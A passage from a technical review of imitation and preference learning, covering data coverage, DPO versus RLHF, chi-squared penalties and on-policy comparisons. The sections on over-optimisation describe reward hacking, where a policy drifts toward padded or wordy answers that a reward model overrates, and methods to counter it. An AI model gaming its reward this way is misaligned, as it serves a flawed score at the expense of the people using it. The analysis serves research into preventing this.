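Removing the half of the data with the highest totals and training clones on the rest raised the average success rate from 58% to 74% across eight combinations of task, dataset and sensor input. Nearly all of the improvement came from a dataset recorded by 15 untrained people, where the rate rose from 25% to 55%. On Robomimic, where the rate was already above 90%, it rose by only 3 points.

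A small study with older adults had a similar result. Five residents of a retirement facility, most in their eighties, each gave 15 to 20 demonstrations of opening a microwave, and the researchers used these to adapt a large pre-trained robot policy to each person. The robot succeeded in 15% of trials after training on all of a person's demonstrations, and in 38% after training on only the smoothest 60%. All five versions improved, but the individual figures are rough because each version had only 20 trials.

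Discarding half the data probably reduced state coverage, though Sojib and colleagues did not measure it. They acknowledge that novices' recoveries and wider range of states can help a policy. But a cloned policy imitates the overshoots as well as the recoveries, and in these datasets the overshoots evidently did more harm than the recoveries and added states did good. An offline learner with rewards might have made use of the same runs, so these results are stronger evidence against cloning novices' demonstrations without filtering them than against coverage.

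Variety can be harmful even when every demonstrator is competent. Sojib and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Belkhale and colleagues, which found that choosing diverse data without regard to quality doesn't always help. The effect depends on whether the states or the actions vary. Suppose half the drivers pass a parked van on the left and half on the right. A clone that predicts the average steering angle will drive into the van. More drivers won't fix this, but footage of each manoeuvre from more starting positions would help the clone complete it. Policies that can represent several distinct actions avoid this averaging, but they need enough examples of each action.

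### Estimating quality from the data

If a learner has neither rewards nor expert labels, it may still be able to estimate which actions were good. Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues (2026), in *SynIL*, start from a finding in neuroscience that skilled people coordinate their joints, so that a few underlying patterns account for most of the movement. For each short stretch of a demonstration, SynIL computes

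$$\xi = \log \zeta + \eta \log \bar\sigma$$

where $\zeta$ measures how well a few patterns explain the movement, $\bar\sigma$ measures how much movement there is, and $\eta$ sets the balance between them. Without the second term, standing still would get a high score. A network then learns to divide each stretch's score among its individual steps, and an offline learner uses the results as rewards.

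SynIL keeps the poor demonstrations, so the learner can still learn from the effects of clumsy actions and from the good parts of bad runs. Tanaka and colleagues report that it substantially outperformed cloning on both simulated walking and the mixed-skill Robomimic data. On the Robomimic tasks, it also outperformed offline learning with the true rewards, which are too infrequent to give much guidance. But coordination is only a proxy for quality, and a well-coordinated movement towards the wrong object would also score well.

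*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses differences between demonstrators instead. It assumes that every demonstrator mixes the same good behaviour and the same bad behaviour, in unknown proportions. A classifier is trained to predict who recorded each action, and the proportions are estimated from its predictions. Suppose driver A acts well 90% of the time and driver B 30% of the time, and both recorded equally many frames. A good action then comes from A with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, and a bad one with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5%. In practice the 90% and 30% aren't known in advance, so the method alternates between estimating each driver's skill and scoring the actions. An expert has to judge at least one example, because the classifier's predictions don't show which of the two behaviours is the good one.

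The learner then practises in the environment with these scores as rewards, and the scoring model is updated using the learner's behaviour. Pan and colleagues report results close to those from training on only the optimal part of the data, even when each demonstrator acted well only 5% to 15% of the time. Some of this success presumably comes from practice, which a purely offline learner doesn't get.

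The method depends on demonstrators differing in skill. If drivers A and B take bends too fast equally often, the classifier can only output 50% for those frames. With the proportions above, the method would convert that output into a 60% chance that the driver was right.

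## Coverage in preference data

Pairwise comparisons are another way to supply the rewards that records of human behaviour usually lack. But a comparison depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses, so the learner may still be unable to rank the responses even with many judgements of each one.

Preference data need to cover pairs of responses as well as the responses themselves. Suppose labellers compare answer A with answer B a thousand times and answer C with answer D a thousand times, and the results put A one point above B and C one point above D. Scores of 1, 0, 6 and 5 for A, B, C and D would fit these results, but so would 6, 5, 1 and 0. The learner therefore can't tell whether A or C is better, even though each answer has been judged a thousand times. A few hundred comparisons of B with C would link the two pairs and put all four answers in order.

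### Comparing whole trajectories

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much coverage of this kind a learner needs. They study comparisons between *trajectories*, which are complete records of an episode. For a language model, a trajectory is a prompt and the whole response. Each comparison sets a trajectory from one source, $\mu_0$, against a trajectory from another, $\mu_1$. Their method has four steps:

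1. Find the reward function that best explains the labellers' choices.
2. Keep every other candidate reward function that explains them almost as well.
3. For each policy, find the smallest lead over a reference, such as the average trajectory from $\mu_1$, that any of these functions gives it.
4. Choose the policy with the largest such lead.

Jiang and Xie's pessimistic approach for large state spaces can also use a reference, but with preference data the reference is necessary, because comparisons constrain differences in reward but not absolute rewards.

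For a candidate reward function $r$ and the true one $r^\star$, let

$$\Delta_r(\tau^0,\tau^1) = \big[r^\star(\tau^0) - r^\star(\tau^1)\big] - \big[r(\tau^0) - r(\tau^1)\big]$$

be the candidate's error about the difference between two trajectories. The coverage coefficient for a target policy $\pi$ is then

$$C_r = \sup_r \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0\sim\pi,\;\tau^1\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[\Delta_r\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0\sim\mu_0,\;\tau^1\sim\mu_1}\big[\Delta_r^2\big]}}$$

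or zero if that is negative. The numerator is the candidate's error about the target policy's lead, and the denominator is its typical error on the recorded pairs. If some candidate fits every recorded pair but misjudges the lead, as can happen with answers A and C, the coefficient is infinite.

To come within $\varepsilon$ of the target policy, the learner needs a number of comparisons roughly proportional to $C_r^2\kappa^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\kappa$ is one divided by the slope of the preference curve at its flattest point. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, $\kappa$ is about 5 if total rewards range over one point and about 150 if they range over five, so the wider range can require almost 900 times as many comparisons. This is because labellers prefer the better response 99.3% of the time when it leads by five points and 99.8% when it leads by six, so comparing an excellent answer with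 a terrible one gives little information about the size of the gap.

In the worst case, $C_r^2$ equals the largest ratio between how often the target policy produces a whole trajectory and how often that trajectory appears in the data. This makes it harder to learn from imperfect demonstrators, because it's no longer enough that someone does each part of the task well. Zhan and colleagues show that in a task with $H$ steps, an ordinary per-step coefficient of $C$ can correspond to a trajectory coefficient of $C^H$, which is about a million when $C = 2$ and $H = 20$. They also prove that for some problems with good per-step coverage, the learner's loss stays above a fixed level however many comparisons it has.

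A two-step task shows how this can happen. At each step a robot turns left or right, and the rewards for the two turns add up. Half the recorded episodes go left and then right, and the other half go right and then left. Each turn makes up half the data at its step, so the per-step coefficient of any fixed route is 2. Labellers find the two recorded routes equally good. They would do so whether only left turns earned a point or only right turns did, so the best route could be left-left or right-right. More comparisons of the same two routes can't distinguish these cases, but a learner that saw the reward for each turn could do so after one episode.

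Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, nevertheless prove a guarantee that needs only state-action coverage. They assume that rewards add up over the steps, and that both trajectories in a pair come from one behaviour policy, which chooses each action based only on the current state. The two-step task breaks this last assumption because the second turn depended on the first. If the demonstrators had chosen each turn independently, a quarter of the episodes would go left twice, a quarter would go right twice, and one comparison in eight would be between these two routes. Under Ren and Xie's assumptions, the loss is at most about $H^2\sqrt{C/n}$ times constants that depend on the preference curve, where $C$ is the ordinary coefficient and $n$ is the number of comparisons.

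This result is more useful for robots than for language models, whose state-action coefficient is already a ratio between whole responses.

Judging only whole trajectories also increases the amount of data a learner needs. Ren and Xie show that when each trajectory has a single score, the number of trajectories needed can grow as $H^4$, while the known lower bound with a reward at every step grows as $H^3$. At 100 steps, that is a hundredfold difference. If a trajectory counts as a success only when every step is right, as in a mathematical proof, any offline learner may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, even with a coefficient of 2. For 30 steps, that is about a billion trajectories.

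Labellers can also compare two actions in the same state, such as two ways to continue a half-finished solution. Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee for this case when close calls between the best action and the others are rare. The guarantee then holds if the data include the states that the best policy visits, one action in each pair covers that policy's choices, and the other ranges over all the available actions. Developers can meet the last condition because they decide which alternatives to show.

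### A response that nobody compared

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning against a reward model start from the same comparisons, and researchers initially described them as equivalent in theory. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, show that they need different amounts of coverage. In this analysis the reference policy writes the responses that labellers compare, and the coverage conditions limit the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$:

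- **Global coverage** requires the ratio to be at most $C_{\text{glo}}$ for every policy, prompt and response.
- **Local coverage** requires it to be at most $C_{\text{KL}}$, but only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

Global coverage is close to impossible for a language model. One possible policy always gives the response that the reference policy is least likely to give, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least one divided by that response's probability under the reference policy. If the response has 40 tokens, each with a probability of one half, this lower bound is about a trillion.

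DPO treats $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ as the reward of response $y$, apart from a constant for each prompt, and adjusts the policy until these implied rewards explain the labels. An example with three responses shows what can go wrong:

1. The reference policy writes $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the time each and never writes $y_3$, so no comparison includes $y_3$.
2. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a true lead of 0.1 for $y_1$, the best policy writes $y_1$ 73% of the time and $y_2$ 27% of the time.
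3. Suppose the learned policy's implied rewards for $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both too low by 0.01. Each probability is then about a tenth lower, at 66% and 24%.
4. Probabilities add up to 100%, so the remaining 10% goes to $y_3$.

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two implied rewards, which is still exactly right, so the loss would be the same for a policy that gave $y_3$ 99% of the probability. DPO has no guarantee even under Song and colleagues' more favourable assumption that the implied rewards themselves are nearly correct, as they are in the example. Because the reference policy gives $y_3$ zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite, and so is the loss on the penalised objective. A real language model gives every response some probability, so in practice the divergence is finite and the damage depends on how bad $y_3$ is.

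Reinforcement learning avoids this failure if the reward model's scores are bounded between $-R'$ and $R'$. The trained policy does at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero. Its score can be at most $2R'$ higher, so its penalty is at most $2R'$ and its KL divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$. A policy that gave any weight to $y_3$ would exceed that limit. If the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is $\varepsilon$, the loss is at most proportional to $C_{\text{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The corresponding bound for DPO is proportional to $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

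The scores must be bounded, because an unlimited score for $y_3$ would bring the failure back. Developers commonly clip or normalise rewards anyway. Reinforcement learning also differs from DPO in that it applies its penalty to fresh samples from the current model, while DPO evaluates the model only on recorded responses. Computing the penalty on fresh samples requires no human labels.

Song and colleagues proposed hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which trains on the labelled pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty computed on the model's own unlabelled responses. They tested it on TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge.

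| Model size | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO's KL from reference | HyPO's KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

Each figure is an average of three runs. HyPO also did better than DPO when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for general chat, but it improved on the original model on only one of two benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled win rate was 26.0% before this fine-tuning, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, the score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 with DPO and was almost unchanged, at 8.09, with HyPO.

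HyPO still did worse than full reinforcement learning on summarisation. Song and colleagues conclude that their theory may not explain all of reinforcement learning's advantage, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better. They also note that they tested few models and benchmarks and haven't shown that local coverage is necessary.

DPO often works without the global coverage of responses that it seems to need and that language models never have, partly because responses share features. Song and colleagues prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the data can cover all the relevant combinations of features without containing the best response. DPO can then lower the probability of both responses in the recorded pairs and raise that of a better one outside the data. Researchers had noticed that DPO often makes even the preferred responses less likely,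 and this result shows that such a drop can be desirable. Without suitable shared features, the drop may instead make a worse response more likely.

How well these methods work depends on the loss function as well as on coverage. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) point out that the original derivation of DPO relies on unstated coverage assumptions. Their bound depends on the coverage of the data and the curvature of the loss function. DPO's logistic loss flattens when the model already separates two responses by a wide margin, whereas a squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. In their summarisation test, the squared loss did better.

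### When scores rise and quality falls

As training against a reward model continues, the reward scores can keep rising while the true quality of the responses falls. Researchers call this *over-optimisation* or *reward hacking*. In their review of RLHF, Liu and colleagues list typical symptoms, such as repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated answers that score well but people dislike.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) attribute over-optimisation to a failure of coverage. The policy moves away from the responses that people judged and towards others that the reward model scores inaccurately. Unlike ordinary overfitting, this can happen even when the reward model does well on held-out comparisons, because the trained policy writes different responses from those in the comparisons. As support, they cite the finding that collecting fresh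 feedback during training reduces the problem.

Suppose 99.9% of the reference policy's answers are ordinary, with a true value of 1 and a reward model score of 1. The other 0.1% contain unusual padding and are worth nothing, but the reward model scores them 4 because it was trained on hardly any judgements of such answers. The reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's answers is still only 0.016. The policy that maximises the score minus a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ and rescales. With $\beta = 0.5$, the share of padded answers rises from 0.1% to 29%. The average score rises from 1.00 to 1.86, while the average true value falls from 1.00 to 0.71. With $\beta = 0.3$, 96% of the answers are padded.

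*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a sufficiently low test error guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed level of test error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can have that error and still lead to a bad policy. The paper also finds that similar problems remain when training penalises departures from the reference policy.

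Test error is an average over the data, so the rarer an answer is, the less a mistake about it raises the error. In the example, a developer would need a test error below 0.00025 to be sure that the padded answers' scores were within half a point of the truth. If those answers were ten times rarer, the test error would have to be below 0.000025.

### Why the KL penalty is weak

The KL penalty restrains the policy but doesn't prevent this, because the penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. With $\beta = 0.5$, the padded answers became nearly 300 times as common, but the KL divergence was only 1.4. When true rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ times as likely as before. For $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a standard setting for DPO, this factor is nearly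 500 million.

Huang and colleagues use the *chi-squared divergence* instead, which depends on the ratio itself. Up to constants, the new penalty is $\beta C^\pi$, where

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This is a coverage coefficient that uses the average ratio instead of the largest one. If the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is $\varepsilon$, its average error on responses from $\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{C^\pi\varepsilon}$. In the padding example with $\beta = 0.5$, $C^\pi$ is 83, so the limit is $\sqrt{83\times 0.016} = 1.15$ points, and the reward model does overrate the policy by that much. Penalising $C^\pi$ is therefore a form of pessimism, because it gives a policy a lower value when the reward model's errors could affect it more.

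The table gives the share of padded answers under each penalty.

| Penalty | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 29% | 96% |
| Chi-squared | 0.4% | 0.6% |

The chi-squared penalty would suppress the padded answers just as much if they really were worth 4 points. A good response that the reference policy hardly ever produces will stay rare unless the developer lowers $\beta$ a great deal.

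To avoid training a separate reward model, Huang and colleagues turned this penalty into a small change to DPO. DPO chooses the policy that maximises the sum, over all labelled pairs, of

$$\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. The new method, χPO, replaces each $\log z$, where $z$ is the ratio of new to old probability, with

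$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

and clips the resulting difference to between $-2R_{\max}$ and $2R_{\max}$.

DPO can substitute the policy for the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula because the best policy under a KL penalty satisfies $r = \beta\log z$ plus a constant for each prompt, where $z$ is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. Adding a chi-squared penalty changes that relation to $r = \beta(z + \log z)$ plus a constant. The KL penalty is still needed because the chi-squared penalty alone can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and the substitution then fails.

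Suppose a pair has a reward gap of 1, with $\beta = 0.05$ and a rejected response whose probability hasn't changed. To match the gap, DPO has to make the preferred response $e^{20}$ (nearly 500 million) times as likely, while χPO has to make it only 18 times as likely. A probability can't exceed 1, so the increase DPO needs is often impossible, and it has to create much of the gap by lowering the rejected response's probability instead.

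With $n$ labelled pairs and a suitable $\beta$, χPO's loss relative to any chosen policy $\pi^\star$ is at most about

$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^\star}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of failure and $V_{\max}$ limits the range of the implied rewards. The coefficient belongs to the single policy $\pi^\star$, so this is a guarantee under single-policy coverage. The best $\beta$ depends on $C^{\pi^\star}$, which the developer doesn't know. Choosing $\beta$ without it gives a bound proportional to $C^{\pi^\star}$ rather than its square root. The exponential factor in $R_{\max}$ has the same source as $\kappa$ earlier, namely that labels say little about large gaps.

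Huang and colleagues also construct a problem in which χPO's loss falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, while DPO's falls as $1/\log n$ even with the best choice of $\beta$. At these rates, halving the loss reached with 1,000 comparisons takes a million comparisons for DPO and 4,000 for χPO.

They then trained language models on TL;DR with both methods. A smaller $\beta$ and more passes through the data (epochs) let the policy move further from the reference.

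| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the difference is smaller than the uncertainty from three runs each. χPO mainly helped at settings where DPO collapsed, and its best result was hardly better than DPO's best. Protection at those settings is valuable to a developer who can't easily check which settings are safe, but less so to one who can stop training at the right moment.

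The guarantee also requires preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry formula. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can represent that cycle. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough for general preferences, which can include such cycles.

### Learning without explicit pessimism

*Greedy sampling* means fitting a reward function to the comparisons and using it with no deduction for uncertainty, a deduction known as pessimism. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is enough to learn from a fixed set of comparisons, and that the number of comparisons needed for a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon$ rather than the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$. The result appears to make pessimism unnecessary, and it extends to general preferences, including circular ones.

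Four assumptions make the faster rate possible: the true reward function is among the candidates, rewards lie between 0 and 1, the data cover the reference policy, and success is measured as the reward minus the KL penalty. The penalty makes staying close to the reference policy part of the goal. Every policy that could be optimal then gives each response between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times its reference probability. Data that cover the reference policy therefore cover all of these policies to some degree, leaving no badly covered policy for pessimism to exclude. The penalty also makes the best policy change smoothly with the reward estimates, so the loss depends on the square of the estimation error, which produces the faster rate.

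With $\eta = 1/\beta$ and Bradley-Terry preferences, the sufficient number of comparisons includes the factor $6\eta e^{2\eta+1}$, which is about 120 when $\beta = 1$ but about $8\times 10^{19}$ when $\beta = 0.05$. The guarantee is therefore informative when the penalty is strong but useless at the settings developers commonly use with DPO. Huang and colleagues avoid this exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ and measure success by the true reward alone, which is closer to what a developer wants.

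Wu and colleagues ran small simulations with six possible responses and $\beta = 1$. The learner collected new comparisons as it went, and greedy sampling did almost as well as methods that deliberately explore uncertain responses. The simulations did not compare greedy sampling with pessimism on fixed data, where over-optimisation arises.

### Pessimistic reward models

Another way to apply pessimism is to lower the reward model's scores for responses where those scores are uncertain. A common way to estimate this uncertainty is to train several reward models on the same comparisons and measure how much their scores differ. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three rules for combining the scores: take the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

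Suppose three reward models score an ordinary answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and a strange answer 0.5, 1.0 and 6.0. The strange answer has the higher average, 2.5 to 2.0, but the lower minimum, 0.5 to 1.9. Subtracting half the variance from the average leaves the ordinary answer at almost exactly 2.0 and lowers the strange one to about −0.6. Averaging helps only to the extent that the models' errors cancel out, while taking the minimum or subtracting variance penalizes answers on which the models disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* proposes replacing the single score with a probability distribution over scores, from which one can derive an adjusted reward to use in ordinary training.

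These rules don't help if the models agree on a wrong score, which is quite possible when they learn from the same comparisons. Song and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

A different approach measures how unusual a response is. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this to best-of-$N$ selection, in which a model writes $N$ responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger $N$ makes it more likely that the sample includes a strange response with a mistakenly high score. If 0.1% of responses are padded, a sample of 10 has about a 1% chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 1,000 has about a 63% chance. The method subtracts a penalty from each score that is larger for more unusual responses. It assumes that good responses are typical, so, like the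 chi-squared penalty, it may lower the score of an unusually good answer.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a policy and a reward model against each other. The policy learns to produce responses that score highly, while the reward model learns to give those responses low scores. This should expose responses that the reward model overrates and lower their scores before the final policy trains on them. The aim is a reward model reliable enough for a policy to maximise without a KL penalty.

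All of these methods except the last need a good estimate of uncertainty, and it isn't clear which estimate to use. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several on language-model reward models and found that the best one varied from case to case. The comparison left out policy training to judge the uncertainty estimates by themselves, so it didn't test whether the methods that ranked well prevent over-optimisation.

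## Comparing responses from the model being trained

Developers can have the current model write new pairs of responses during training and get a person or another model to judge them. These on-policy comparisons usually produce better models than a fixed dataset, but it isn't obvious why, because they differ from a fixed dataset in several ways at once. They include a wider range of responses, since the model keeps changing, and this increases coverage. The responses also improve as the model does, which increases optimality. Finally, they stay close to what the model would write now, which is another kind of coverage, but of the policy in training rather than the best policy.

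### Replaying an online run

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tried to separate these explanations. An offline method trains on a fixed set of pairs, and an online method trains on pairs that the current model writes. The researchers compared the two on four public datasets of human comparisons: one of summaries, two of assistant replies judged for helpfulness or harmlessness, and one from Chat Arena, a website where users vote on chatbots' answers. The experiments worked like this:

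1. Train an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model to predict people's choices, and use it to relabel the dataset. From then on, its judgements count as the truth.
2. For the offline method, train a policy with 770 million parameters directly on the relabelled pairs.
3. For the online method, train a second preference model, also with 770 million parameters, on the same relabelled pairs. The policy then writes pairs of responses, this smaller model labels them, and the policy trains on the results.
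4. Have the golden model compare each trained policy's responses with those of a strong fixed policy on 2,048 prompts.

The online learner therefore had no judgements from people or the golden model beyond those the offline learner had. Both learners used IPO, a loss related to DPO.

As the policies moved away from the starting model, their win rates rose and then fell, the usual sign of over-optimisation. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally did better, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The gap was wide for summaries and helpfulness and narrower for the other two. The researchers tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, so better tuning doesn't explain the online method's lead.

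To test coverage, they saved every pair the online policy had written, along with its label. An offline learner that receives these pairs in their original order repeats the online run, because it starts from the same model and takes the same steps. They then shuffled the pairs and trained on them again. Shuffling leaves coverage unchanged because the prompts, responses and labels are the same, yet training on the shuffled pairs worked hardly any better than training on the original dataset. A little shuffling did no harm, but performance dropped sharply once the pairs were far enough out of order.

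The exception was Chat Arena, where the shuffled replay came much closer to the online result. For that dataset, having the right responses may matter more than training on them at the right time. But a developer can't get those responses without first completing an online run.

This experiment doesn't refute the theorems about coverage, which apply to a learner that finds the best fit to all its data. A network trained in small steps can reach a different result if it gets the same data in a different order.

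Shuffling also leaves some of the early, poor responses until the end of training, so low quality might have been the problem. Tang and colleagues tested this by having the finished online policy generate both responses in every pair and the golden model judge them. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly, and it remained much worse than the policy that had generated the data.

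Two further mixtures helped to show what was missing:

| Who wrote the two responses | Written by, or close to, the starting model? | Offline result |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Both | Hard to beat |
| Starting model and online policy after 800 steps | One | About as good, depending on the dataset |
| Online policy after 800 steps and after 4,000 steps | Neither | Worse |
| Online policy after 4,000 steps, both responses | Neither | Worse |

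The original responses count as close because the starting model had trained on all of them. A large quality gap between the two responses didn't help by itself. It seemed essential that at least one response was something the starting model might have written.

A likely reason is that a comparison shows only which of two responses is better. Suppose the starting model writes rambling summaries and the fully trained model writes crisp ones. Comparing two crisp summaries doesn't show that either is better than a rambling one, but using them as demonstrations would teach the model to be crisp.

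Consistent with this explanation, the shuffled replay matched the online run quite well when Tang and colleagues trained only on the preferred response in each pair, which is close to behavioural cloning. Coverage also explained more of the gap in larger models. As the policies grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the shuffled replay closed much of the distance to the online result on two of the three tasks. Ordinary offline training caught up more slowly.

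A policy's accuracy on recorded comparisons is a poor guide to how well it will write. When the researchers used the policies to judge the dataset's pairs, the offline policies picked the preferred response 60% to 70% of the time, while the online policies did so less than half the time. Offline training had achieved its immediate goal, but the online policies wrote better responses.

These results date from 2024, and the largest model was small even then. Later experiments with different models of up to 8 billion parameters also found that online training does better, but researchers disagree about why.

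### How each round improves the next

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, from January 2026, attributes the advantage to how coverage changes during training. According to its *coverage improvement principle*, a large enough batch of on-policy comparisons moves the model into a region where every policy covers the target better, so the next batch is more informative.

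The main theorem treats each whole response as one action and assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Policies have the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ known features of the response and $\theta$ is a list of $d$ weights, whose overall size is at most $R$. The target $\theta^*$ gives the best policy under a KL penalty. In each round, the current policy writes two responses to each of $n$ prompts, an accurate judge labels them, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch.

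Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage coefficient for the target among policies whose weights lie within a distance $r$ of $\theta^*$. It equals 1 at $r=0$ and can grow as fast as $e^{2r}$. If the current policy is within $r_k$ of the target, then with high probability the next one is within $r_{k+1}$, where

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{A\,C(r_k)}{n}$$

and $A$ collects constants and logarithms. For illustration, suppose that $C(r)=e^{2r}$, that the starting policy is 3 units from the target, and that the first batch is just large enough to halve that distance. The table treats the bounds as exact. In the offline column, the starting policy writes every batch.

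| Batches so far | Coefficient of the policy that wrote the latest on-policy batch | Distance, on-policy | Distance, offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.33 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

The offline learner keeps paying for the starting policy's poor coverage, while the on-policy learner pays for it once. But the batches have to be large enough. With batches a tenth of the size, the bound after the first round would be 4.7, further from the target than the starting point, so the theorem would guarantee no progress. The batch size therefore has to be roughly proportional to $C(R)$. If it is, then after $K$ rounds

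$$\|\hat\theta_K-\theta^*\|^2 \;\lesssim\; \max\left\{R^2\eta^{2K},\; \frac{A}{n}\right\}$$

where $\eta$, a number below 1, is the factor by which each round shrinks the distance. The starting error disappears exponentially fast, and what remains depends on the batch size but no longer on the starting policy's coverage.

In the worst case, a method limited to responses from the starting policy needs about $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to come within $\varepsilon$ of the target. On-policy DPO needs about $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds, each with a batch of about $C(R)$ or $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, whichever is larger. With $C(R)=10{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ignoring constants, on-policy DPO needs 40,000 comparisons and the limited method needs a million. If coverage worsens quickly with distance, the middle rounds can use smaller batches. The first batch has to be large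 because coverage is poor, and the last has to be large because the final policy must be precise.

The paper also describes a sampler that takes half its data from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen in advance to spread evenly over the features. It needs only two rounds, and the number of comparisons required no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. So deliberately broad sampling can provide a benefit that staying close to the current policy doesn't. But finding the fixed distribution requires solving an optimisation problem over the possible responses to every prompt, and the experiments don't include this sampler.

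They do test on-policy DPO, first on a summarisation task, where a small Pythia model improved through five rounds with a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The offline baseline made five passes over the first round's data, but it levelled off after one pass and then got worse. That data came from the starting model, and data of this kind worked best for Tang and colleagues. On general chat with Llama 3 8B, three on-policy rounds raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4%, while three passes of offline training reached 41.3%.

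The theorem can't explain the gap Tang and colleagues found, though. It assumes that an accurate judge labels every new batch, which gives the learner new information about people's preferences. Their judge had learned about preferences only from the offline dataset.

### Is checking easier than writing?

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why it would help to train a reward model and sample from the policy. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and sampling adds none.

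Comparing responses from the model being trained provably doesn't help under ideal conditions. DPO and RLHF both look for the reward function that best explains the comparisons. If they can represent the same reward functions and both optimise perfectly, they produce the same policies. This is true however many comparisons there are and however well they cover the responses.

This result seems to contradict the proof by Song and colleagues that DPO needs global coverage while reinforcement learning needs coverage only near the reference policy. But their proof relies on a bound on the reward model's scores and places none on the rewards DPO implies. Under those conditions, the two methods don't represent the same functions, so both results can be true.

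Swamy and colleagues ran summarisation experiments under conditions close to those of their theorem. They used the DPO loss throughout and trained the reward model on the same human comparisons, from the same starting model. For the online runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and the two that the reward model scored highest and lowest became the new pair. GPT-4o then judged the trained policies' summaries against human-written ones. The win rates below are from a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

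| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

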